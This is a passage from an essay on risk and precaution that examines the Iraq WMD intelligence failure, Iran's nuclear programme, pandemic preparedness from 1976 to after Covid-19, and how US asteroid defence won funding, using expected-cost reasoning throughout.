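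The error also spread to the chemical assessment. A senior analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to believe that Iraq had little left of its chemical programme. Curveball's claims changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. They also noticed more suspicious activity at Iraqi ammunition depots, without realising that satellites were photographing the depots more often. The chemical and biological judgments therefore supported each other much less than two independent findings would have.

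### How the doubts disappeared

The estimate contained many caveats, but some were easy to miss. The agencies twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before admitting, on page 13, that they knew even less about its nuclear work than they had before the Gulf War. Articles in the President's Daily Brief, a collection of short intelligence reports, sometimes had headlines more alarming than the text. Repeated articles on one subject could also look like growing confirmation when they all relied on the same source.

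The public saw even fewer caveats. A week before Congress voted on the use of force, the CIA released an unclassified version of the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the two texts and shows that the CIA removed "we judge" and "we assess" from five key findings. In a finding on Iraq's weapons programmes, for example, "We judge that Iraq has continued" became "Iraq has continued". The CIA also removed the confidence levels and the dissents by the State Department, the Energy Department and the Air Force, although some of its other cuts made Iraq look less dangerous.

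The Commission gives a fairly innocent explanation for the omissions. The White House had asked for a public paper in May 2002, so the agencies were writing two documents at once and lost caveats when they tried to reconcile them. This could explain why phrases like "we assess" were left out, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the missing dissents.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the failure, called the intelligence agencies' conclusion reasonable but wrong. He thought that correcting their mistakes would have made them less certain without changing their basic view. *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* quotes a passage in which Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, considers this a devastating criticism. A 60% or 70% chance that Iraq was making the weapons would not have satisfied any members of Congress who wanted proof beyond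 reasonable doubt.

### Having weapons and using them

In the action threshold, p is the probability of a disaster. For Iraq, p is h × u, where h is the probability that it had banned weapons and u is the probability that, if it did, it would use them against the United States or give them to terrorists. The estimate was badly wrong about h, but it said openly that little was known about u. It judged that Saddam was holding back from attacks on the United States for fear of giving it a stronger reason for war, but would probably attempt them if he believed his regime was about to fall. An invasion could therefore make u larger.

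In September 2002 Lawrence Lindsey, the president's economic adviser, guessed that a war would cost $100 billion to $200 billion. Suppose that it cost $200 billion and eliminated the risk of an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. The war would be worth its cost only if the chance of that attack was above 20%. If there was a 90% chance that Saddam had the weapons, the chance that they would lead to such an attack if he had them would need to exceed 22%. If there was a 65% chance that he had them, it would need to exceed 31%. On these figures, whether the agencies should have been 90% or 65% sure matters less than what Saddam would do with the weapons, a question that got much less attention.

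The best argument for war was that a nuclear attack might do $10 trillion of damage, which would lower the threshold for war to 2%. But intelligence agencies thought Iraq was probably about five years from having a bomb unless it could buy the nuclear material abroad, so there was time to try cheaper options first.

Iraq let UN weapons inspectors return in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the UN's nuclear agency, reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for the other weapons, said that the remaining work would take months. The inspectors had found no stockpiles, but they could not account for some of Iraq's old chemical and biological weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* points out. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Supporters of the war could fairly reply that Saddam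 had readmitted the inspectors only because an army was gathering nearby, and that the army could not wait there indefinitely. That was a reason to set a deadline for the inspections, but hardly a reason to end them in March, when the inspectors had just discredited two of the main nuclear claims.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney replied that even if the chance was only 1%, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty.

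Acting on a 1% risk is often sensible. If an attack would cost $1 trillion, it is worth spending up to $10 billion to remove a 1% chance of it. Treating that chance as a certainty would justify spending up to $1 trillion. It would also make better intelligence almost useless, since the response would be the same at 1%, 60% or 90%. Other worst-case rules are easier to defend.

Suskind presents the one percent doctrine as a guide to the administration's wider policy, including Iraq. But officials did not ask the public to support a war on a 1% chance. In August 2002 Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. Leaders who are willing to act on a small probability may still need to claim certainty to persuade people who are not.

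### Did politicians bend the intelligence?

The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analyst's judgment, and every analyst it interviewed denied that this had happened. But it did not examine how leaders used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) criticizes the commissioners for apparently questioning no senior official outside the intelligence agencies. It also asks why the same managers and methods had produced more cautious estimates until 2002. It adds that the CIA removed two analysts from their posts after they pressed for corrections.

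The last two points are weaker evidence of political pressure than they seem. Curveball's reports began in 2000, before Bush took office, and the tubes came to light in 2001, so new evidence explains part of the change, even though that evidence was bad. The two analysts lost their posts after the invasion, so their treatment shows that the CIA was slow to admit its mistakes, but not that anyone pressured it beforehand.

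The evidence for a subtler influence is stronger. An Energy Department analyst told the Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Ellen Laipson, a former vice-chair of the council that produces the estimates, argues in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that the Commission asked too narrow a question. Analysts earn rewards for pleasing the officials they serve, and these officials openly disdained views that differed from their own, so no one had to order analysts to change their wording.

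The timing also suggests that the estimate did not lead to the decision. Congress requested it, while the White House had asked only for a paper it could publish. While the agencies were writing it, many analysts already thought war was inevitable. Meyer therefore seems right to blame politicians for the response, but the intelligence was worse than he acknowledges. The agencies could have identified the tubes and should have distrusted Curveball. Their mistakes made it easier for the administration to win support for a war it probably wanted anyway.

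### The British inquiries

The British government published a dossier in September 2002 that included the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. British intelligence was more cautious than the CIA about Iraq's aluminium tubes and told ministers that it had no definitive evidence linking them to a nuclear programme. Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) found no deliberate distortion, but criticised the dossier for leaving out warnings about how limited the intelligence was.

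Sir John Chilcot's *Report of the Iraq Inquiry* (2016) was harsher. It found that the British government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty and had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options. In July 2002, before either country published its dossier, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote to Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." Blair also went ahead despite warnings that an invasion would increase the threat from al-Qaeda.

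### The cost

In 2023 the Costs of War project at Brown University estimated that the United States had spent about $1.8 trillion on the wars in Iraq and Syria, and that the total would reach $2.9 trillion with veterans' care up to 2050. It also estimated that violence had killed between 280,000 and 315,000 people in Iraq since the invasion. About 4,500 American and 179 British service personnel died.

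The case for calling the war an overreaction depends on what was known in 2003, not on these totals, which nobody could have known then. Officials already had a less drastic precaution that was producing results, and their own agencies doubted that Saddam would attack unless someone tried to overthrow him.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The evidence about Iran was better than the evidence about Iraq in one respect, because UN inspectors had measured Iran's enriched uranium. But it was uncertain whether Iran's leaders meant to build a bomb. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the agencies believed Iran was not building one, although its uranium stockpile was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. When Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June, President Trump openly rejected the agencies' view, saying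 he did not care what Gabbard had said. American leaders in 2002 had instead overstated what their agencies believed.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026, *New York Times*) reports that preventing an Iranian bomb was Trump's chief reason. That month the inspectors estimated that Iran held about 970 pounds (440 kilograms) of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for nine or ten bombs after a few weeks of further processing. This was far stronger evidence of capability than anyone had about Iraq, but it did not show that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

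Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reported that by July American intelligence believed Iran's new supreme leader wanted a nuclear warhead. That assessment came after the war had begun, so it cannot show what Iran intended before, and the attacks may have helped create the ambition. The benefit of the war is also uncertain. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that the main sites were severely damaged but that enough uranium may have survived for up to ten bombs. Iran has barred inspectors from its most sensitive sites, so outsiders now know less about the uranium than they did before the bombing.

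## Why does pandemic preparation rise after outbreaks and then fade?

Pandemics recur, and influenza alone caused four between 1918 and 2009. States can be sure that another will come, but they cannot know when it will start or which pathogen will cause it.

The long record allows rough estimates of the odds. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) used it in *Pandemic risk* to estimate that influenza pandemics cause an average of 720,000 deaths and about $500 billion in losses a year, or 0.6% of the world's income. Most of the $500 billion is the value of the lives lost. They also cite an insurance-industry model that puts the chance of an outbreak as bad as 1918 at 0.5% to 1% a year. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* cites an estimate of 2% to 3% a year for a pandemic at least as large as Covid-19, which comes to 18% to 26% over a decade.

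The expected loss, pL in the action threshold, is about $500 billion a year. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated that pandemic preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. That spending would pay for itself if it prevented 2.1% of the expected loss. If Fan and colleagues' figure is ten times too high, the spending would have to prevent 21%, which is harder but not far-fetched. Even a rough estimate of the odds therefore makes a good case for steady spending.

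Pandemic preparation is politically hard to sustain because most of the expected loss comes from rare, severe pandemics. In most years the preparations go unused, and most outbreaks that raise an alarm turn out to be small, as American officials painfully learned in 1976.

### The swine flu at Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, fell ill with what looked like flu. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. In February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three other soldiers had swine flu, which had rarely infected people without contact with pigs since the 1920s. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg 1978), a study for the health secretary who inherited the problem, explains that this alarmed the CDC because hardly anyone under 50 was likely to be immune, and because scientists believed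 that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Many also thought that pandemics came in cycles. Edwin Kilbourne, a prominent influenza researcher, had just written in the *New York Times* that they came every eleven years, citing those of 1946, 1957 and 1968.

By March, investigators had found 13 sick soldiers and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

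When the CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They did not share these numbers at the meeting because they saw them as personal judgments rather than science, but they later told Neustadt and Fineberg. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum that called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility". When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked what the probability was, an official answered, "Unknown." Mathews took this to mean more than zero. He thought that was enough to act, since no politician could tell voters after a disaster that the government had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%. The same day he wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus would kill one million Americans that year.

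A repeat of 1918 required the virus both to spread and to be extremely deadly. If each had a 2% chance, as Neustadt and Fineberg think some advisers may have believed, the chance of both was 0.04%. At 20% each, it was 4%. Mathews treated both as certain in his letter.

Sencer later blamed others for the emphasis on the 1918 pandemic. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), he and his former colleague Millar recall that the CDC had deliberately played down that pandemic until a member of Mathews's staff raised it with the White House. But the second fact listed in Sencer's own memorandum was that the new virus was related to the 1918 virus.

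### Making vaccine and injecting it

Stating the odds honestly would probably not have changed the decision to make a vaccine. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was only 2%, and that it would have been no worse than the 1968 pandemic, which killed about 34,000 Americans according to *Heading off the next pandemic*. A vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would have saved 340 lives on average. The programme's budget was $135 million, or about $400,000 for each life saved. That is a little over $2 million in today's money, and American regulators now often accept costs several times higher.

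In March, the government had to decide soon whether to have the vaccine made, but it could have waited to decide whether to vaccinate the whole population in October. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply, so they needed to know within weeks whether to keep their roosters. Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's advisers, asked at what point the government should stop preparing to immunise everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but according to a reporter who was there, nobody answered him.

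The CDC's staff objected to stockpiling because a vaccinated person takes two weeks to become immune, and in that time air travellers could carry the virus across the country. Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination decades later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. The objection was a good reason to be ready to vaccinate quickly, but it didn't justify failing to set any condition for stopping. Fear of blame was another motive, and one official warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

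On 24 March, President Gerald Ford asked a room of eminent scientists whether anyone objected, then offered to see doubters alone. Nobody spoke, though one of them later regretted staying silent. Nobody had invited Alexander. Ford immediately announced that the government would buy enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child".

Disputes over who would pay for any injuries delayed the first injections until 1 October. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Doctors had found only one new case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs. Then Minnesota and other states reported that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis. Early data suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common among the vaccinated, according to *Responding to Vaccine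 Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. The government halted the programme on 16 December.

*Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the extra risk at about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly 450 cases. Sencer and Millar argue that this risk would have been trivial beside the benefit if swine flu had been spreading. They are right, but it was not spreading, and by October the southern hemisphere's winter had also passed without an outbreak. They defend the programme by arguing that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They also note that the 1918 virus caused few outbreaks between April and late summer, so a quiet spring proved little. These are good arguments for making the vaccine, but officials overreacted by continuing to vaccinate people in the autumn, when the chance of a pandemic had fallen and nobody had planned to reconsider.

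### The 2009 pandemic

The next great alarm was about H5N1 bird flu, which killed six of the 18 people with confirmed infections in Hong Kong in 1997. When it returned in 2003, about 60% of the people known to have caught it died. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* (Iskander, Strikas and colleagues, 2013) describes how the American government responded by stockpiling H5N1 vaccine and starting to buy enough antiviral drugs to treat a quarter of the population. Several other governments, including Britain's, signed contracts that reserved vaccine for them if WHO declared a pandemic.

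In April 2009 a different virus, a new H1N1 strain known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States and spread quickly. WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June based on how far the virus had spread, not how many people it killed, but governments had planned their purchases for a much deadlier virus. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated about six million people. The United States discarded around 40 million expired doses in the summer of 2010.

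Some doctors accused WHO of changing the rules. Inside Story quotes two Canadians, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, who wrote that WHO had dropped the requirement for severe disease from its definition of a pandemic shortly before the appearance of a virus that met only the new definition. WHO replied that severity had never been part of its formal definition, although until May 2009 its website had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths. Others pointed out that some of WHO's expert advisers had undisclosed ties to drug companies. A 2011 review for WHO, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had also studied the 1976 programme, criticised the secrecy but found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions.

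Meyer thinks bird flu had taught epidemiologists to expect a lethal virus and act early. He adds that health bodies gave too little weight to the economic and political downsides of acting, which were not their responsibility. These factors are enough to explain the purchases without a conspiracy.

Although the pandemic was mild, WHO counted about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths, and later modelling put the first year's toll between 150,000 and 575,000. Infections in the United States peaked in October 2009, when most people still could not get the vaccine. Governments had bought more vaccine than such a mild virus justified, and much of it arrived too late to help.

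Antiviral drugs are a less obvious case. Britain spent £424 million on Tamiflu between 2006 and 2013. A 2014 Cochrane review of the trials concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. When ministers placed the orders, much of the trial data was unavailable to outsiders, so they were partly at fault for buying so much of the drug without insisting on seeing the data.

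### Britain plans for influenza

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that influenza topped Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. Officials were therefore aware of the threat of pandemics, but in the 2017 register they warned that pandemic influenza might kill up to 750,000 people in Britain, while they expected no more than about 100 deaths from any other new infectious disease. Covid-19, a coronavirus disease, went on to kill more than 200,000.

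The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's main plan was written in 2011 on the assumption that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading. Officials therefore prepared to treat the sick and manage large numbers of deaths, but did little work on mass testing, contact tracing or the effects of a lockdown. The stockpile of protective equipment contained no gowns. In 2018 and 2019 the government also paused much of its pandemic work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

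Influenza was a reasonable first choice, since it had caused every pandemic of this kind in living memory. Two coronaviruses had recently caused dangerous outbreaks, SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012, but neither had spread widely in Britain. People with SARS were most infectious when they were visibly ill, which made them easier to isolate, but many people passed on Covid-19 before they had symptoms. Nobody could have predicted in detail a coronavirus that spread this way, but two coronavirus outbreaks in ten years were reason enough not to assume that the next one would stay small.

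After a traveller brought MERS home in 2015 and 38 people died, South Korea changed its laws so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and it expanded contact tracing. Britain ran an exercise on MERS in 2016 but did little with the results. Testing and tracing are useful against many diseases, which is one argument for planning around capabilities instead of specific scenarios.

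### Did preparedness scores mean anything?

In October 2019 researchers published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second. Both then suffered many more Covid-19 deaths per head than some countries with much lower scores.

Early studies seemed to discredit such rankings. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index and the evaluation scores, which are based on expert visits, with Covid-19 deaths reported up to July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths, not fewer, with correlations of only 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluation scores. A correlation of 0.31 means that the index accounted for about 10% of the variation between countries.

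But part of that result came from how countries counted deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that each additional five points on the index was associated with a 10.6% increase in the completeness of a country's death records. A well-prepared country could therefore look worse than a badly prepared one only because it recorded a larger share of its deaths.

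The relationship between preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths also depends on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the two in the larger EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55). The sample is small, and richer countries both scored higher and got vaccines sooner, so the reversal does not prove that preparation saved lives. It does support the objection by Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, that most of these studies relied on total cases or deaths at one fixed date.

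The scores seem to have measured laboratories, hospitals and plans reasonably well, but they could not measure whether a government would use them promptly. In early 2020, several governments with high scores delayed using them.

### The money comes in bursts

After 1976 the American government wrote its first pandemic plan and began buying flu vaccine for people at high risk. Iskander and colleagues report that the government planned to buy eight or nine million doses. It bought 3.4 million for the first winter and 2.4 million for the second, and then budget cuts ended the programme. Preparation rose and faded in a similar way after later alarms.

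| Alarm | New American money | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | About $940 million in 2002 to prepare state and local health departments | The yearly grant fell to $675 million by 2020, about half as much after inflation |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2005 | $6.1 billion over two years for pandemic influenza | Much of it went on vaccines and drugs, while states received $550 million |
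| H1N1 swine flu, 2009 | About $7.7 billion | Officials did not fully replace the masks they had handed out |
| Ebola, 2014 | $5.4 billion | In 2016 officials moved about $510 million of it to fight the Zika virus |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | Trillions, mostly for economic relief | Congress did not fund an $88 billion preparedness plan proposed in 2022 |

Some of this decline is sensible, because money for treating Ebola patients should stop when the patients recover. The decline in the first row is more worrying, because those grants paid for staff and laboratories that health departments need before an outbreak, and the expected loss from pandemics did not halve between 2002 and 2020.

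Research funding can also fade after an outbreak ends. SARS disappeared in 2004, and interest in vaccines against it soon declined. A team in Texas had a vaccine ready for human trials by 2016 but could not find funding for the trials. The vaccine might not have worked against Covid-19, but the trials would have given scientists a head start.

A false alarm can also make the next government less willing to spend on preparation. French politicians and newspapers ridiculed the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for buying too much vaccine in 2009. France also had more than a billion masks at the time, but by early 2020 the state's reserve was down to 117 million surgical masks. The ridicule was not the only cause, since officials had made employers responsible for much of the supply in 2013 and many of the old masks had deteriorated. But no minister had much to gain by asking for another billion,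 and voting studies suggest that voters reward disaster relief more than prevention.

The preparations that last best are institutions with their own staff and budget. In 2006, at the height of the worry about bird flu, Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. BARDA survived the quiet years that followed, and in 2020 it helped pay for most of the American Covid-19 vaccines.

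### After Covid-19

WHO members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but it is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Poorer countries want a guarantee that if they share samples of a new virus, they will get some of the resulting vaccine, because rich countries bought most of the early supply in 2009 and 2021. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their output during a pandemic, at least half of it free.

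Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), and now aim to present it to the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). In September they still disagreed about which pathogens to cover and how to treat laboratories and genetic databases (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Some delegations saw no reason to rush, but one of the agreement's architects warned that month against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador said negotiators had made considerable progress on both access and sharing (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über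 Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

The United States will not be bound by the result. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, citing the organisation's handling of Covid-19. The country, which had been WHO's largest funder, left in January 2026.

The administration also cut vaccine development. In May 2025 it cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna for influenza vaccines, including one against H5N1. That August it began winding down 22 BARDA projects, worth nearly $500 million, on vaccines that use messenger RNA (mRNA), the technology behind Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory viruses that mutate quickly. The administration still funded pandemic vaccines, putting a similar sum into an older method that uses whole, inactivated viruses.

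H5N1 was still circulating at the time of these decisions. The virus had spread through American dairy herds in 2024, and by July 2025 the United States had recorded 70 human cases and one death. The CDC ended its emergency response that month because human cases had become rare. It is reasonable to scale down an emergency team when cases fall. Britain had bought more than five million doses of H5 vaccine in December 2024, a modest precaution for a country of nearly 70 million people.

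Cancelling the mRNA projects is harder to defend, because speed is most valuable when the evidence is thin. Manufacturers can design an mRNA vaccine within days of receiving a virus's genetic sequence, and they do not need eggs to make it. In 1976 the egg supply forced the government to commit in March, when it knew of only one outbreak. With a faster vaccine, officials could wait for better evidence before ordering hundreds of millions of doses and still have them in time.

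## How did asteroid defence win funding with no recorded catastrophe?

Spending on asteroid defence grew without any disaster comparable to the outbreaks that usually precede funding for pandemic preparation. The largest impact of modern times occurred in 1908, when an asteroid about 40 metres wide exploded over a thinly populated part of Siberia. The explosion flattened trees and caused damage up to 35 km away, according to ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026). NASA nevertheless spent about $157 million on asteroid defence in 2019, more than 40 times as much as in 2009.

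### Why the risk can be calculated

An asteroid's path depends almost entirely on gravity, so astronomers who have measured its position on several nights can work out roughly where it will be decades later. Further measurements make the forecast more precise. NASA's Sentry system uses the full range of orbits that fit the measurements to calculate the chance of an impact over the next hundred years. Experts may disagree about how much harm an impact would do, but they largely agree on how to calculate its probability. Nobody could calculate the odds this way for weapons that Iraq might have hidden.

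Astronomers can also estimate how many asteroids they have missed. If a new search turns up 100 large asteroids and 95 of them are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete. The true figure may be a little lower, because both searches tend to find the same easy-to-spot asteroids. *From Detection to Deflection* (2025), a briefing by the House Subcommittee on Space & Aeronautics for a congressional hearing, gives these estimates for asteroids and comets that come near the Earth's orbit.

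| Diameter | Estimated number | Share found | Possible effect of an impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | Up to 1,000 | About 95% | Global |
| Over 140 m | Up to 25,000 | About 44% | Regional |
| Over 50 m | Over 230,000 | Under 8% | Destruction in a city |
| Under 50 m | Tens of millions | Under 1% | Small or none |

Turning such numbers into expected deaths takes a few assumptions. Suppose that an object of 140 metres or more hits the Earth once every 20,000 years on average, and that it does as much damage as an asteroid between 50 and 200 metres wide that passed the Earth in June 2020 would have done. If that asteroid had hit, it would have levelled buildings more than 20 km away, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's audit of the whole programme, *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). A circle with a 20 km radius covers about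 1,260 square kilometres. The Earth has about 16 people per square kilometre, counting the oceans, so a circle placed at random would contain about 20,000 people on average. If they all died, the expected toll would be 20,000 deaths every 20,000 years, or one a year.

Most such impacts would be at sea or on empty land and kill few people, but a rare hit on a large city could kill millions. The estimate is probably too low, because it treats every impacting asteroid as if it were near the bottom of the size range and leaves out tsunamis.

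Now suppose that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits once every 500,000 years and kills a quarter of humanity, mostly by ruining harvests. That would be about 2 billion deaths, or an average of 4,000 a year. In this example the largest asteroids hit 25 times less often than the smaller ones but account for nearly all the expected deaths, so it made sense to look for them first. Astronomers have now found about 95% of them, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The undiscovered 5% account for about 200 expected deaths a year.

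### From Jupiter to an unfunded mandate

In 1989 an asteroid called Asclepius passed close to the Earth, and the next year Congress told NASA to study the danger. The resulting Spaceguard study proposed a worldwide search, but NASA did not start one. In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet, Shoemaker-Levy 9, hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. The House of Representatives then asked for a programme to find objects more than a kilometre wide. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of them within ten years and began spending about $4 million a year. It reached the goal around 2010.

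NASA spent only roughly $50 million on this first search over 12 years. In the example above, the largest asteroids would kill 400,000 people on average over a century. Suppose that the search located three-quarters of them, and that governments could deflect only one in ten of those on a collision course. The search would save 30,000 lives on average, at less than $2,000 each. Even if these assumptions overstate the deaths a hundredfold, the cost is still under $200,000 a life. Scientists understood the danger well enough to make this kind of estimate by the early 1990s, so the delay until 1998 looks like clear neglect.

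In 2003 a team of scientists advising NASA recommended extending the search to objects as small as 140 metres. In December 2004 astronomers calculated that Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres wide, had an almost 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029, but within days they found older images that ruled this out. A year later Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of objects 140 metres or wider by 2020, but provided no money to do it. For several years NASA kept spending about $4 million a year on asteroids, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel.

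### What brought the money

In *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019), Casey Dreier attributes the later increases to NASA's other plans. Dreier is chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration and wants more spending on asteroids. In early 2010 President Obama cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon, and his new plan included a visit to an asteroid. His budget also proposed raising spending on asteroid searches from $3.8 million to about $20 million, partly because the search might find "destinations and resources" for astronauts. NASA proposed doubling that amount for 2014 because it wanted to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon and first had to find a suitable one.

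The Planetary Society's later presentation, *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, sums up the pattern as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". The dates allow a rough test of this claim.

| Period | Outside event | Policy | NASA's yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–98 | Comet hits Jupiter | Search for objects over 1 km | About $4 million, from 1998 |
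| 2004–09 | Apophis scare | Mandate for 140 m objects | Stayed at about $4 million |
| 2010–12 | None | Plan to send astronauts to an asteroid | Rose to $20.4 million |
| 2013–14 | Meteor over Chelyabinsk | House repeats the 140 m mandate | Rose to $40.5 million |
| 2017–19 | None | Test of asteroid deflection | Rose from $60 million to $157 million |

The claim about funding fits most of these dates. No impact or scare preceded the fivefold increase that NASA requested in 2010. Dreier points out that the White House had already settled its request for the next increase when an asteroid about 18 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, injuring more than 1,000 people. But Congress did not pass that year's budget until January 2014, so the explosion may have helped the increase survive.

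The last increase is harder to attribute to an "internal" cause. Congress began funding the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft designed to hit an asteroid and change its path, before NASA formally proposed the mission. Dreier thinks the reason was probably local, since the Maryland laboratory that managed DART was finishing its previous spacecraft and had no other planetary mission to run. That is an "internal" cause only if the term includes politics in Congress as well as NASA's own plans, and a claim that broad is hard to disprove.

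It is also hard to show that outside events drove policy, because there were so many. The Planetary Society lists a close approach in 1989, the discovery of a giant crater in 1990, the return of a comet in 1992 and the impact on Jupiter in 1994. Almost any law passed in the early 1990s would have followed one of these within two years. Some policies had other origins. NASA's advisers proposed the 140-metre goal before anyone discovered Apophis. In January 2016 NASA created its Planetary Defense Coordination Office, citing a 2014 audit that criticised the programme as loosely organised.

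Dreier's better argument for the importance of internal politics is that the reasons for searching were the same in 2010 as in 2005. However, in early 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a report on what larger budgets could achieve, and NASA cited it. Congress had requested the report, so its earlier interest may have helped to produce the money after a delay. The money also outlasted the plans that had helped to justify it. In 2017 NASA cancelled the mission to tow an asteroid, but in 2019 it was spending $59 million on searches and related research, in addition to its spending on DART.

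### A successful test and a late search

In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened the asteroid's orbit by about 33 minutes, from just under 12 hours. This result made searching for dangerous asteroids more valuable, because finding one saves lives only if someone can deflect it or evacuate the people below. But NASA has tried this method on only one asteroid, and a real deflection would need years of warning.

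By April 2025 astronomers had found about 45% of the objects of 140 metres or more, up from 24% in September 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. At that rate they would reach 90% in the late 2040s, and the remaining objects are likely to be harder to find. NASA is therefore building a space telescope called NEO Surveyor. It will detect asteroids by their heat, which makes dark ones easier to find, and will see many that approach from the direction of the Sun, as the Chelyabinsk meteor did. NASA expects it to reach the 90% goal within 10 to 12 years of operation, or around 2040, twenty years after the date Congress set.

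Tight budgets have delayed the telescope and raised its cost. In 2021 NASA expected it to cost up to $991 million and to launch in 2026. The project needed $174 million for 2023 but received $90 million, so NASA revised the schedule. By November 2022 the estimated cost was $1.6 billion, with a launch no later than June 2028. In October 2026 NASA announced that the telescope's sunshade was ready and that development was continuing (NASA, 2026).

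The telescope is less clearly worth its $1.6 billion than the first search was worth its cost. On the earlier assumptions, asteroids of 140 metres or more would kill 100 people on average over a century. Raising the share found from 45% to 90% would save at most 45 of them, at about $36 million each, more than American regulators usually accept. The case improves if the telescope also finds some of the missing kilometre-wide asteroids, since finding a tenth of them would save up to 2,000 lives on average, at about $800,000 each. Counting the property damage avoided would strengthen the case further. But Congress's failure to fund the 2005 mandate promptly was a less serious mistake than the delay in starting the first search.

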